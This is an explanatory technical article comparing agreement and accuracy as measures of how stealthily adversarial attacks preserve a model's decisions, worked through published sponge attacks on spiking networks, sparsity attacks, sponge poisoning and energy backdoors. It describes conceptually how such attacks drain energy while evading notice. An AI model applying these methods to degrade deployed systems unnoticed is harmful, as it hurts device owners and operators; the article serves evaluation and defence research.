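# Agreement with the clean prediction and accuracy against the true label: two measures of whether an adversarial attack leaves a model's decisions intact

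## The two measures and how they are related

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input, often too slightly for a person to see, to make the model behave in a way its operator did not intend. The best-known attacks cause classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, to give wrong answers. Other attacks leave the answer unchanged but affect something else. A sponge attack increases the energy or time a model uses to process an input, while other attacks alter the explanation or confidence a system reports with its prediction. Attacks of this second kind work best when nobody notices them, so researchers who publish one usually also report how much of the model's ordinary behaviour it preserves.

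Some evaluations of adversarial attacks compare the model's prediction on the altered input with its prediction on the original, while others compare it with the correct answer. The two measures can give very different results for the same attack. For example, a model may keep 91% of its original predictions but be right on only 79% of the altered inputs, even though the attack lowered its accuracy by just one percentage point, from 80%.

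### Definitions

Suppose a phone app uses a classifier f to name the bird in a photograph. The clean input x is the photograph as the camera took it, and the attacked input x′ is the same photograph after an attacker has altered it. The clean prediction f(x) is the name the app gives the clean photograph, right or wrong. The true label y is the correct species for the clean photograph according to the dataset.

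Agreement is the share of inputs on which the attacked prediction equals the clean prediction. Some papers call it preservation.

agreement = P[f(x′) = f(x)]

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs on which the prediction equals the true label.

accuracy under attack = P[f(x′) = y]

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the clean inputs minus accuracy under attack, and it is negative if the model does better under attack.

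Suppose the photograph shows a robin and the app answers "sparrow" both before and after the alteration. That photograph raises the agreement figure because the answer stayed the same, and lowers the accuracy figure because the answer is wrong.

The two measures also require different data. To compute agreement, a researcher runs the clean and attacked versions of every input through the model and compares the outputs, without needing the true labels. An attacker who makes x′ from x has both versions, and so can measure agreement on unlabelled recordings. Accuracy under attack requires labels but not the clean inputs, although calculating the drop in accuracy also requires a figure for clean accuracy.

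Research on robustness makes the same distinction. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, list three common definitions of an adversarial example. Under "prediction change", the attacked prediction differs from the clean one, which is the complement of agreement. Under "corrupted instance", the attacked prediction differs from the true label of the clean input, which is the complement of accuracy under attack. Under "error region", the attacked prediction differs from the true label of the attacked input itself. Researchers can seldom measure error-region errors because they usually have no labels for the altered inputs. Accuracy under attack therefore uses the clean input's label and assumes that the alteration did not change the true label, which is reasonable for small alterations.

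### Three kinds of changed prediction

An attack can change the clean prediction from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. It can also leave a right or wrong prediction unchanged, so each input has five possible outcomes. Suppose the researchers test the bird app on 1,000 photographs and it names 800 correctly before the attack.

| Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Share | Photographs out of 1,000 |
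|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | a | 760 |
| right | wrong | b | 40 |
| wrong | right | c | 30 |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | d | 20 |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | e | 150 |

The five shares add up to one. Clean accuracy is a + b, accuracy under attack is a + c, and agreement is a + e. It follows that

accuracy drop = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

1 − agreement = b + c + d

Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes offset each other in the accuracy drop, and changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect it. Every changed prediction lowers agreement. For the bird app, 90 of the 1,000 predictions change, so agreement is 91%, but accuracy drops only one point, from 80% to 79%.

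Churn is b + c, the share of inputs whose correctness changes in either direction, and is 7% here. Several papers that compare successive versions of a model instead use "churn" for every changed prediction, including d, so their churn equals one minus agreement.

### In what sense agreement is conservative

Since b, c and d are shares and cannot be negative, the difference between b and c is never larger than their sum, and adding d can only make the sum larger:

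|accuracy drop| = |b − c| ≤ b + c + d = 1 − agreement

So the change in accuracy, up or down, is never larger than the share of predictions that changed. If an attacker reports 98% agreement, accuracy on those inputs moved by at most two percentage points, and no labels are needed to show this. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) mean this when they call agreement "the conservative metric" in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, a study of energy attacks on spiking neural networks. Agreement is conservative for an attacker who claims to have done no visible harm, because it counts every changed prediction against the attack, including those that went from wrong to right. For an attacker who wants to change predictions and reports one minus agreement as a success rate, the same inequality is favourable, because that rate is at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

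High agreement with the clean predictions implies a small change in accuracy, but many predictions can change even when accuracy barely does. An attacker who reports only a one-point drop in accuracy therefore has not shown how many predictions changed.

It is also a statement about changes, though it is easy to misread as one about levels. In the example, agreement is 91% and accuracy under attack is 79%, so the "conservative" measure gives the better-looking figure. The 12-point gap is e − c, where e is the 150 photographs the app got wrong in the same way with and without the attack, and c is the 30 it got right only under attack. The attack did not cause those 150 errors. The like-for-like comparison is between the 9% of predictions that changed and the one-point drop in accuracy.

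Sampling error is another practical reason to look at both measures. With 1,000 inputs, the 95% interval is about ±1.8 points for agreement and ±1.6 points for the accuracy drop. A measured accuracy drop of one point is therefore hard to distinguish from no drop, whereas a change in 9% of predictions is clearly distinguishable from no change.

An attack meets the bound exactly when every changed prediction goes from wrong to right, or every one goes from right to wrong. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, studied alterations that push a model towards the correct answer, which a dishonest party could use to make a poor model pass an inspection. Their image-recognition network was right on 94.4% of clean test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 100% of the altered ones. Every wrong prediction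 became right and every right one stayed right, so b and d are zero, c is 5.6%, and agreement is 94.4%. The same network design, trained on data with 90% noisy labels, went from 9.8% to 100%, so agreement is only 9.8% and accuracy rose by 90.2 points.

Tao and colleagues also prove a worst-case counterpart of the identity for 1 − agreement. They define the stability risk as the share of inputs whose prediction can be changed by some alteration of a permitted size. It is the share of inputs with correct predictions that an alteration can make wrong, plus the share with wrong predictions that an alteration can change to another class, correct or not. The usual adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which a worst-case alteration leaves the model wrong, is the clean error rate plus the first of these shares. It has no term for wrong-to-right changes because an adversary trying to cause errors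 would not correct one.

They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist alterations. Its accuracy was 82.1% on clean images and 53.3% on images altered to cause errors, a drop of 28.8 points. Other alterations could correct 76.8% of its wrong predictions. An attacker free to aim for either kind of change could alter at least 42.5% of all predictions, compared with the 28.8% counted by the drop in accuracy.

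### What two accuracies reveal about agreement

Many papers print accuracies and no agreement figure. A reader can still work out a range.

The top of the range is the bound rearranged: agreement is at most 1 − |accuracy drop|. For the bottom, consider the photographs the app names correctly before the attack, 80% of the total, and the ones it names correctly afterwards, 79%. Together these make 159%, and there are only 100% to go round, so at least 59% of the photographs must belong to both groups. On each of those the app gives the true label twice, which is agreement. In general,

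clean accuracy + accuracy under attack − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |accuracy drop|

For the bird app, agreement could have been almost anywhere from 59% to 99%, and it was 91%. If the accuracies add up to less than 100%, the lower limit is negative and rules out no values.

The reasoning applies to any two lists of predictions for the same items, whether they come from one model on two versions of the input or from two models on the same input. Most of the published results compare two models. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91%. If the new model only corrects some of the old one's mistakes, 1% of predictions change. If the two models make mistakes on entirely different inputs, 19% change. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli,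 Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the share of changed predictions is at most the sum of the two error rates, which is another form of the lower limit on agreement. It also points out that two imperfect models can agree on everything, including their mistakes, and concludes that test accuracy is not enough to infer how much two models disagree.

Their experiments support this. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 five times, varying only the sources of randomness in training. Accuracy averaged 91.7%, and the resulting models disagreed with one another on 8.0% of test images, roughly the middle of the permitted range of 0 to 16.7%. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, and trained on ordinary processors, accuracy averaged 91.8% and disagreement fell to zero. With the same precautions on graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable,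 accuracy was again about 91.8% and disagreement was 3.7%. The accuracies alone would not have revealed these differences in disagreement.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that retraining produced more disagreement on images the models misclassified than on images they classified correctly. This pattern may not hold for adversarial attacks, but it is a reason to expect c and d to matter for a model that makes many errors before the attack.

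*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares networks with people by measuring how often two decision makers are both right or both wrong on the same image. For accuracies p and q, it derives a range from |p + q − 1| to 1 − |p − q|. The upper limit is the same as for agreement, but the lower limit differs when both accuracies are low, because two different wrong answers count as a match. Two decision makers who are each right 30% of the time must both be wrong on at least 40% of the images, yet with enough classes they need never give the same answer. In the bird app, this measure would be 93%, which is agreement plus the 2% of changes from one wrong answer to another.

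Geirhos and colleagues correct this count for luck, since two accurate decision makers will both be right on most images even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Right-or-wrong outcomes that were independent, at accuracies of 80% and 79%, would match on 67.4% of the photographs. Their corrected score is the excess over that level as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

(0.93 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.79

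In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that if one decision maker copies some of the other's outcomes and otherwise draws at random at the same accuracy, the score equals the proportion copied. This interpretation is less direct when the accuracies differ, and a large difference makes a high score impossible, so they advise against interpreting the score without considering both accuracies. The score is also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

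The correction fails for a model that makes no errors. If exactly one of the two accuracies is 100%, the score is zero regardless of the other accuracy. Raw agreement is easiest to interpret in this case.

### When the two measures coincide

If the model is right on every clean input, the attack has no wrong predictions to correct, exchange for other wrong predictions, or leave unchanged, so the shares c, d and e are all zero. Agreement and accuracy under attack then both equal a, and the accuracy drop equals b, which is one minus agreement.

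Real models come more or less close to this. The difference between agreement and accuracy under attack is e − c. Both shares are parts of the clean error rate, so the difference cannot exceed it. Under any attack, the two figures will be within 2 points of each other for a model with 98% clean accuracy, but can be 24 points apart for a model with 76%. Much of the apparent conflict between papers that use different measures may be due to differences in their models' clean accuracy.

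Some researchers remove the difference by testing only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. On these inputs, agreement and accuracy under attack both equal a / (a + b), which is 95% for the bird app. This 95% is not comparable with either the 91% or the 79%.

With only two classes, such as "spam" and "not spam", a wrong prediction that changes has to become right, so d is zero. One minus agreement is then b + c, the accuracy drop is b − c, and the pair of figures determines both shares:

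b = (1 − agreement + accuracy drop) / 2

c = (1 − agreement − accuracy drop) / 2

If a spam filter has 91% agreement and a one-point drop in accuracy, the attack has changed 5% of its decisions from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. With more than two classes, there are three unknowns and two equations, so the formula for b, the share that changes from right to wrong, gives only an upper limit. For the bird app, that limit is 5% and the true value is 4%. With the accuracy drop alone, the limit would be 21%, the whole error rate under attack, and with agreement alone it would be 9%, which is a good reason to report both figures.

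### What agreement leaves out

A preserved prediction may be wrong. Of the 910 predictions that the bird app keeps, 150 were wrong before the attack. An app that answers "pigeon" to every photograph has 100% agreement under every attack. Wang and colleagues note that a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction passes any test that only measures changes, which is partly why they switched to the true label for their own overall measure of robustness. The defect matters less for measuring what an attack did than for judging whether a model is any good, since a poor model can have 99% agreement.

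The bound based on overall agreement also holds only for the inputs as a whole. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 photographs show kingfishers, the app recognises all of them, and an attack makes it miss every one while leaving the other 980 answers unchanged. Agreement is 98% and accuracy drops by two points, as the bound permits, but agreement on the kingfisher photographs is zero. The bound also applies within any group of inputs if it is calculated from that group's own agreement.

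Agreement measures only whether the predicted class stays the same. A classifier normally computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one, so the probability of "robin" can fall from 99% to 51% without affecting agreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues observed large differences in these probabilities between retrained models, even on images that all the models classified correctly. Agreement also doesn't measure the explanation that accompanies a prediction, the time the model takes or the energy it uses, so an attack can change any of these while agreement stays at 100%.

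## An energy attack on spiking networks that reports both measures

In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos published two sponge attacks on spiking neural networks and reported both agreement and accuracy under each attack on three datasets. A reader can use the two figures to work out how many predictions each attack changed and how many of those changes are not reflected in the drop in accuracy.

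### Why the input affects the energy

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through spikes, brief pulses that are either present or absent. Incoming spikes raise a neuron's internal charge, which leaks away between spikes. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to every neuron it feeds. Each output neuron represents one class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has spiked most often by the end of the recording.

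On a neuromorphic chip, which is hardware for spiking networks, each spike triggers a small update, called a synaptic operation, at every connection it passes through. *Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip* (Yao, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that draws only 0.42 milliwatts at rest and whose processor works only when events arrive from its camera, whereas an ordinary neural network normally performs the same calculations even if its input is all zeros. An attacker who makes a spiking network fire more often therefore makes it use more energy. Yao and colleagues also found that spiking networks normally fire at similar rates on different natural inputs, which provides a fairly steady baseline for measuring an increase.

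Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy instead of measuring it on a chip. They multiplied the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy of one operation on Intel's Loihi chip. *Optimizing the energy consumption of spiking neural networks for neuromorphic applications* (2019) supports this approach because it attributes most of the active power of such chips to synaptic operations. But the estimate leaves out the power a chip draws when idle and the energy used to update each neuron's charge. *NeuroBench* (2023), a framework for comparing neuromorphic systems, also warns that operation counts do not translate directly into a deployed device's energy use. If an attack raises synaptic operations by 50%, the device's total energy use probably rises by less.

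### One perturbation per input, or one for all inputs

The inputs in this study are recordings from event sensors. Each recording is a grid with one position for each sensor channel at each moment, and each position either has a spike or does not. The attacker flips some of these positions.

The per-input attack computes a new set of flips for every recording. It adjusts them over many rounds to increase firing throughout the network, keep the number of flips low, and keep the spike count high for the class the network predicted on the clean recording. The third aim means the attack partly optimises for agreement, much as an earlier attack on spiking networks did, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). Because this aim uses the clean prediction rather than the true label, it helps preserve wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

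This search is slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, finding the best flips took on average 1.1 seconds for a one-second speech recording, 4.6 seconds for a 0.3-second recording of a digit, and about four minutes for a 1.45-second gesture. An attacker could hardly run it between a live sensor and the network, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos present the per-input attack as an upper limit on what a sponge attack can achieve.

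The universal attack applies one fixed set of flips to every recording. The authors compute the set once, in about a minute, from ten training recordings per class, and applying it to a new recording takes almost no time. They consider this attack the realistic threat.

The authors built the universal perturbation to increase firing alone and measured agreement afterwards. The calculation averages, over the training recordings, how much a flip at each position would increase the network's firing. More firing is the aim on every recording, but the recordings belong to different classes, so a flip that strengthens the answer "three" on one may weaken the answer "eight" on another. The authors argue that these opposing effects on the answers cancel out and leave an uninformative average. Agreement still influenced the result indirectly, because they chose the attack's settings to balance extra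 firing against agreement before fixing them for the experiments.

The argument about cancelling effects is plausible, but averages of this kind can be useful. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, averaged the effects of flips on classification over a whole dataset and obtained a fixed perturbation that changed most predictions. A fixed perturbation can probably change predictions more easily than it can preserve them, since it can push many inputs in the same direction to change them but has to leave every input in its own class to preserve them.

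### The results under both measures

Raptis and Stratigopoulos call agreement "preservation" and accuracy under attack "sponge accuracy". They describe agreement as "an attacker-side metric", because it measures whether the attack leaves the network's decisions unchanged, and accuracy as "the defender-side metric", because it measures whether the deployed model has got worse. They also describe agreement as "the conservative metric used in the sponge-attack literature".

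They tested both attacks on three networks, one for each dataset. NMNIST contains event-camera recordings of handwritten digits, in 10 classes. SHD, the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, contains spoken English and German digits that a software model of the inner ear has converted into spikes, in 20 classes. IBM DVS Gesture contains event-camera recordings of hand and arm gestures, in 11 classes. In the table, energy inflation is the number of synaptic operations on the attacked input divided by the number on the clean input.

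| Attack and dataset | Test inputs | Energy inflation | Agreement (95% Wilson interval) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shift in time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, NMNIST | 10,000 | 1.50× | 99.46% (99.3–99.6) | 98.2% | 97.7% | −31.7 of 300 steps |
| Per-input, SHD | 2,264 | 1.61× | 99.91% (99.7–100.0) | 76.15% | 76.06% | −26.4 of 250 steps |
| Per-input, IBM | 264 | 2.60× | 98.48% (96.2–99.4) | 86.7% | 85.2% | +5.7 of 1,450 steps |
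| Universal, NMNIST | 10,000 | 1.19× | 91% (89.9–91.1) | 98.2% | 90.2% | +41.55 of 300 steps |
| Universal, SHD | 2,264 | 1.24× | 73% (71.3–74.9) | 76.15% | 65.8% | −6.6 of 250 steps |
| Universal, IBM | 264 | 1.09× | 89% (84.2–91.9) | 86.7% | 81.1% | +11.73 of 1,450 steps |

As with the bird app, agreement is higher than accuracy under attack in every row. Under the universal attack on SHD, 27% of predictions changed, but accuracy dropped by only 10.35 points.

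The per-input attack adds more energy and preserves more predictions than the universal attack, even though it flips more positions. On SHD, it flips about 2,167 positions per recording and changes almost no predictions, whereas the universal attack flips 304 and changes more than a quarter of them. So agreement depends far more on which positions an attack flips than on how many.

The authors say that the universal attack delivers 43–74% of the per-input attack's spike inflation, but this figure compares total firing, including the spikes that the clean input would have caused anyway. By their energy estimates, the universal attack adds 39% as much energy as the per-input attack on NMNIST, 41% on SHD and 6% on IBM. For a device that classifies one gesture per second, they estimate that the universal attack uses about 70 extra joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year.

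### What the Wilson interval adds

Agreement measured on a test set estimates how often predictions would stay the same on inputs of that kind in general. A 95% interval reflects the uncertainty from testing only some of those inputs. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true agreement rate.

The simplest interval takes the observed share p from n inputs and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when p is close to 0 or 1, and people who design sponge attacks hope for agreement close to 1. The per-input attack on SHD kept 2,262 of 2,264 predictions, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 100.03%. If the attack had kept all of them, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

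The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true share that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it judges each candidate by the spread which that candidate would itself produce. In the form that *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval,

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

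The Wilson interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the simple interval's, and its limits always stay between 0% and 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated data. With 100 test items, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which they recommend, performed well even on much smaller samples.

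For the universal attack on IBM, p is 234/264 and n is 264. The interval is centred at 88.1% with a half-width of 3.8 points, which gives the published range of 84.2% to 91.9%. It is wide because IBM has few test recordings and the width shrinks only with the square root of their number. NMNIST has 38 times as many, and its interval is about one-seventh as wide. On IBM, a changed outcome for one gesture moves the agreement figure by 0.38 points.

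Even this interval may be too narrow. The formula requires independent cases, according to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026). Recordings of the same person are not independent, and the standard IBM test set contains only 6 of the dataset's 29 people, as reported in *Event-based Gesture Recognition with Dynamic Background Suppression using Smartphone Computational Capabilities* (2018). If the attack works badly on the way one of them waves, that affects several predictions at once. SHD has a similar weakness. According to *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks* (2019), two speakers absent from the training data supply most of its test set, and the rest comes from speakers who are also in the training data.

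The intervals also describe one trained network and one universal perturbation per dataset. A perturbation computed from other training recordings might give a different agreement, and an interval from a single perturbation cannot measure that variation.

### How many predictions changed

Raptis and Stratigopoulos state that the per-input attack changed 2 predictions on SHD. The other counts in this section are calculated from their percentages. Their table gives agreement under the universal attack to two digits, but the Wilson interval limits to four. Only one whole number of unchanged predictions fits each pair of limits: 9,052 on NMNIST, 1,656 on SHD and 234 on IBM.

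The accuracies give the net loss of right answers, which is the number of right-to-wrong changes minus the number of wrong-to-right changes. On SHD, the network was right on 1,724 clean recordings and on about 1,490 attacked ones, a net loss of about 234. If the attack corrected c wrong answers, it must have spoiled 234 + c right ones. Those two groups together cannot exceed the 608 changed predictions, so

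234 + 2c ≤ 608, and c ≤ 187

The remaining changes, if any, are from one wrong answer to another. The same calculation for every row gives the following.

| Attack and dataset | Changed predictions | Net loss of right answers | Most wrong-to-right changes possible | Changed predictions per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, SHD | 608 | about 234 | 187 | 2.6 |
| Universal, IBM | 30 | 15 | 7 | 2.0 |
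| Universal, NMNIST | 948 | about 800 | about 74 | 1.2 |
| Per-input, SHD | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Per-input, IBM | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Per-input, NMNIST | 54 | about 50 | a few | about 1.1 |

Under the per-input attack on SHD and IBM, every changed prediction went from right to wrong, so one minus agreement equals the accuracy drop. This is notable for SHD because the network had 540 wrong clean predictions and the attack changed none of them. Agreement on SHD is 99.91% and accuracy is 76.06%, and those 540 errors account for the whole difference.

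The test sets are so small that the net loss of accuracy under the universal attack could be luck. *Performance metrics in machine learning* recommends McNemar's test for comparing two sets of decisions on the same inputs. The test uses only the inputs whose correctness changed, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both directions were equally common. Raptis and Stratigopoulos do not publish the split, but their counts limit what it can be. For IBM, the possible split most consistent with luck is 22 right-to-wrong changes and 7 wrong-to-right ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. The loss is therefore unlikely to be luck, assuming the recordings are independent. For the per-input attack, the split is 4 to 0, which would occur by chance 12.5% of the time and so is only weak evidence that the attack changes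 accuracy.

### Why the measures converge as clean accuracy rises

The universal attack changed 2.6 predictions for each correct answer lost on SHD, 2.0 on IBM and 1.2 on NMNIST. Clean accuracy on these datasets was 76%, 87% and 98%.

Part of the explanation is that changing a prediction always loses a right answer unless the clean prediction was already wrong. The SHD network got 540 of its 2,264 clean predictions wrong. The NMNIST network got only about 180 of 10,000 wrong, so at least 768 of its 948 changes must have gone from right to wrong.

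The number of errors explains only part of the difference. Wrong predictions must also have changed more often than right ones. If the attack on SHD had changed both at the same rate, 27%, it would have changed about 463 right predictions and 145 wrong ones. Even if all 145 had become right, the net loss would have been 318, and the ratio 1.9 instead of 2.6. The counts support the same conclusion for the other two networks, although they do not give the exact rates for any of the three.

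| Dataset | Right clean predictions that changed | Wrong clean predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SHD | 14–24% | 35–69% |
| IBM | 7–10% | 23–43% |
| NMNIST | 8–9% | about 41–82% |

The lower figure for wrong predictions and the higher figure for right ones both apply if the attack corrected as many wrong answers as the counts allow. The higher figure for wrong predictions applies if it corrected none.

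Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw the same pattern among retrained image classifiers. One likely reason is that a wrong answer often wins by only a small margin. If the output neuron for "nine" fires 21 times and the one for "five" fires 20 times, a few extra spikes can reverse the order. Raptis and Stratigopoulos note that the winning class often has only a fragile lead on event data, but they do not compare the leads of right and wrong predictions, so this explanation remains a guess.

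Three networks are also too few to establish how the ratio depends on clean accuracy. They differ in architecture, number of classes and type of sensor, and the attack used different settings for each. A better test would be to attack several networks that differ in clean accuracy on the same dataset.

Better networks exist. *Federated Learning of Spiking Neural Networks under Heterogeneous Temporal Resolutions* (2026) cites best results of 95.1% on SHD and 99.3% on the gesture dataset. *DelRec* (2025) puts the best SHD models at about 93% when researchers do not use the test set for tuning. At 93% clean accuracy, at most 7% of predictions could change without losing a correct answer, compared with 24% for the network in this study. The gap between the two measures on SHD is therefore partly due to the weakness of the attacked network.

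### Whether the predictions stay correct

Raptis and Stratigopoulos define a successful sponge input as one that keeps the clean prediction and substantially raises the number of synaptic operations. But when they describe the consequences, they write that the attacker is satisfied if the device "keeps producing correct, on-time predictions" while the battery drains faster.

For SHD, the accurate word is "unchanged", not "correct", because the network misclassifies 24% of clean recordings. Under the per-input attack, almost one in four of the preserved predictions is wrong. This does not weaken the claim that the device appears to behave normally, because its user would have seen the same errors without the attack.

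"Unchanged" does not fit the universal attack well either. It changes the prediction on 27% of SHD recordings, and by the paper's own definition it fails on those. The results section acknowledges that agreement is lower than for the per-input attack and calls this a deliberate trade for a perturbation that needs no further computation. The abstract reports agreement of at least 98% for the per-input attack, but only the energy inflation for the universal attack, which the paper describes as the more realistic threat. A reader of the abstract could easily assume that the 98% figure applies to both attacks.

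The universal attack raises the number of errors on SHD from 540 to about 774 and on IBM from 35 to 50, an increase of 43% in both cases. On NMNIST, errors rise from about 180 to about 980, or from one digit in 56 to one in 10. SHD has the lowest agreement and the largest accuracy drop, but the relative increase in errors is by far the largest on NMNIST, the dataset with the highest agreement under this attack.

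### Whether they stay on time

To check for delays, the authors measure the time to decision, the earliest step at which the leading class matches the network's final prediction. They subtract the clean value from the attacked value, so a positive shift means a later decision. One step is 1 millisecond on NMNIST and IBM and 4 milliseconds on SHD.

The per-input attack brings decisions forward by about 32 milliseconds on NMNIST and 106 on SHD, and delays them by about 6 on IBM. The authors consider earlier decisions good for stealth. The universal attack brings decisions forward by about 26 milliseconds on SHD and delays them by about 12 on IBM, which is less than 1% of the recording. On NMNIST it delays them by about 42 milliseconds, or 14% of the recording. The text discusses the earlier decisions on SHD, but the delay on NMNIST appears only in a table.

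The time to decision has two limitations. First, it records when the final class first takes the lead, even if another class overtakes it later. If "five" leads after 40 milliseconds, "nine" leads from 60 to 200, and "five" wins in the end, the time to decision is 40 milliseconds, although the network settled on its answer much later. Second, only a device that answers early could reveal the shift, because one that always waits for the end of the recording would answer at the same moment with or without the attack.

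Raptis and Stratigopoulos count an attack as stealthy only if the delay stays below a threshold, but they give no value for that threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the universal attack on NMNIST meets their timing condition.

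## What other energy and slowdown attacks report

Only some sponge-attack papers report agreement, although Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe it as the metric "used in the sponge-attack literature". By their account, an earlier paper on attacking spiking networks reported agreement. Work on ordinary image classifiers and sensor models mostly reports accuracy, and the paper that introduced sponge attacks reports neither.

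### The original sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Their main method starts from a pool of random sentences or images, scores each one only by the energy or time it takes to process, and repeatedly recombines and mutates the highest-scoring 10%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) also describes the starting images as random. A second method, for images only, increases the activity inside the network, and its objective has no term for the prediction either.

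An input made in this way has no clean counterpart, so there is no clean prediction to compare with the model's output. It has no true label either, so both agreement and accuracy are undefined. Shumailov and colleagues report only energy, time and internal activity.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos nevertheless write that these inputs make a model use more resources "while preserving its predicted class". The original paper does not support this. It mentions predicted classes for other reasons. The authors noticed that random images all fell into the same class, and they kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool to preserve its diversity. Raptis and Stratigopoulos probably attributed the aim of later attacks to the first one.

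The attack on translation models could hardly have preserved the output, because much of the energy goes into producing a long output. The model generates a translation piece by piece, and each piece requires more computation. When Shumailov and colleagues sent 50-character inputs to Microsoft's Azure translator, the translations were thousands of characters long, and the response time rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Their aim was denial of service, making a system too slow or too expensive to use. On image classifiers, the same approach raised estimated energy use by only 1–3%.

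A simpler image attack uses nearly uniform pictures, which cause a lot of activity in many networks. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks*, the attacker can either generate such pictures or pick the most uniform photographs from an existing dataset. In the second case the attacked input is the unaltered clean input, so agreement is 100% by definition and gives no information about the attack.

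### Attacks that alter an existing input

Agreement becomes informative when an attack modifies a real input. According to the survey, an early example is the 2020 sparsity attack by Krithivasan and colleagues. Some chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, and this attack alters a photograph so that fewer zeros occur inside the network. It also limits the visible change and penalises misclassification.

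The survey's formula uses the true label in that penalty. This is the same as protecting the clean prediction when the model already classifies the photograph correctly. But if the model is wrong, the penalty pushes it to correct its mistake, which lowers agreement with the clean prediction, as in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.

SpikeAttack (2022), also by Krithivasan and colleagues, applied the idea to spiking networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that it raised the number of spikes by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 and kept the predicted class on more than about 95% of inputs. The survey's formula for SpikeAttack again uses the true label, so the two accounts differ on what the attack was meant to preserve.

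A penalty for misclassification does not ensure that an attack leaves predictions unchanged. In the survey's own test of the sparsity attack on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, fell from 94.49% to 80.24%, while its average energy use rose by 0.2%. The accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a network for phones and other small devices, fell from 94.35% to 21.39%, a drop few users would overlook, while its average energy use rose by 0.8%.

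Early-exit networks have several output points and stop at the first one that is confident enough, which saves work on easy inputs. DeepSloth, an attack by Hong and colleagues, lowers the confidence at these exits so that the network keeps computing. According to the survey, DeepSloth aims to make the probabilities of all classes nearly equal, with no term that favours the clean prediction. A tiny difference in probability then decides which class the network predicts.

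The prediction for the attacked photograph may also come from a later exit than the prediction for the clean one, and two exits can give different predictions for the same photograph. If the later exit is more accurate, an attack that only delays the decision could raise accuracy while lowering agreement. A researcher could separate the effect of the later exit from the effect of the perturbation by also recording what the last exit predicts for the clean photograph.

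### Attacks that alter the model

In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues moved the attack from the input to the training process. A poisoned model uses more energy on every input, so its operator may see nothing unusual in the inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the resulting accuracy drop as "unnoticeable". In the survey's own test on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, poisoning lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 72.90% to 72.70%.

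Given that drop of 0.2 points, the limits derived earlier for two accuracies allow almost any agreement between 45.6% and 99.8%. Agreement here compares two models on the same photographs, and the retrained networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues disagreed on 8% of images without any attack. Some of the changed predictions would therefore be unrelated to the extra energy.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained models that use more energy only when a faint pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. They use accuracy to assess stealth and set two conditions. On ordinary images, the model should match an unpoisoned one in accuracy and energy use, and on images with the trigger, its accuracy should stay high. Their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting these conditions, with 94.36% accuracy on ordinary images and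 92.64% with the trigger. Their MobileNet-V2 for Tiny ImageNet does not. Its accuracy is 69.39% on ordinary images, compared with 72.66% for an unpoisoned model, and falls to 60.66% with the trigger.

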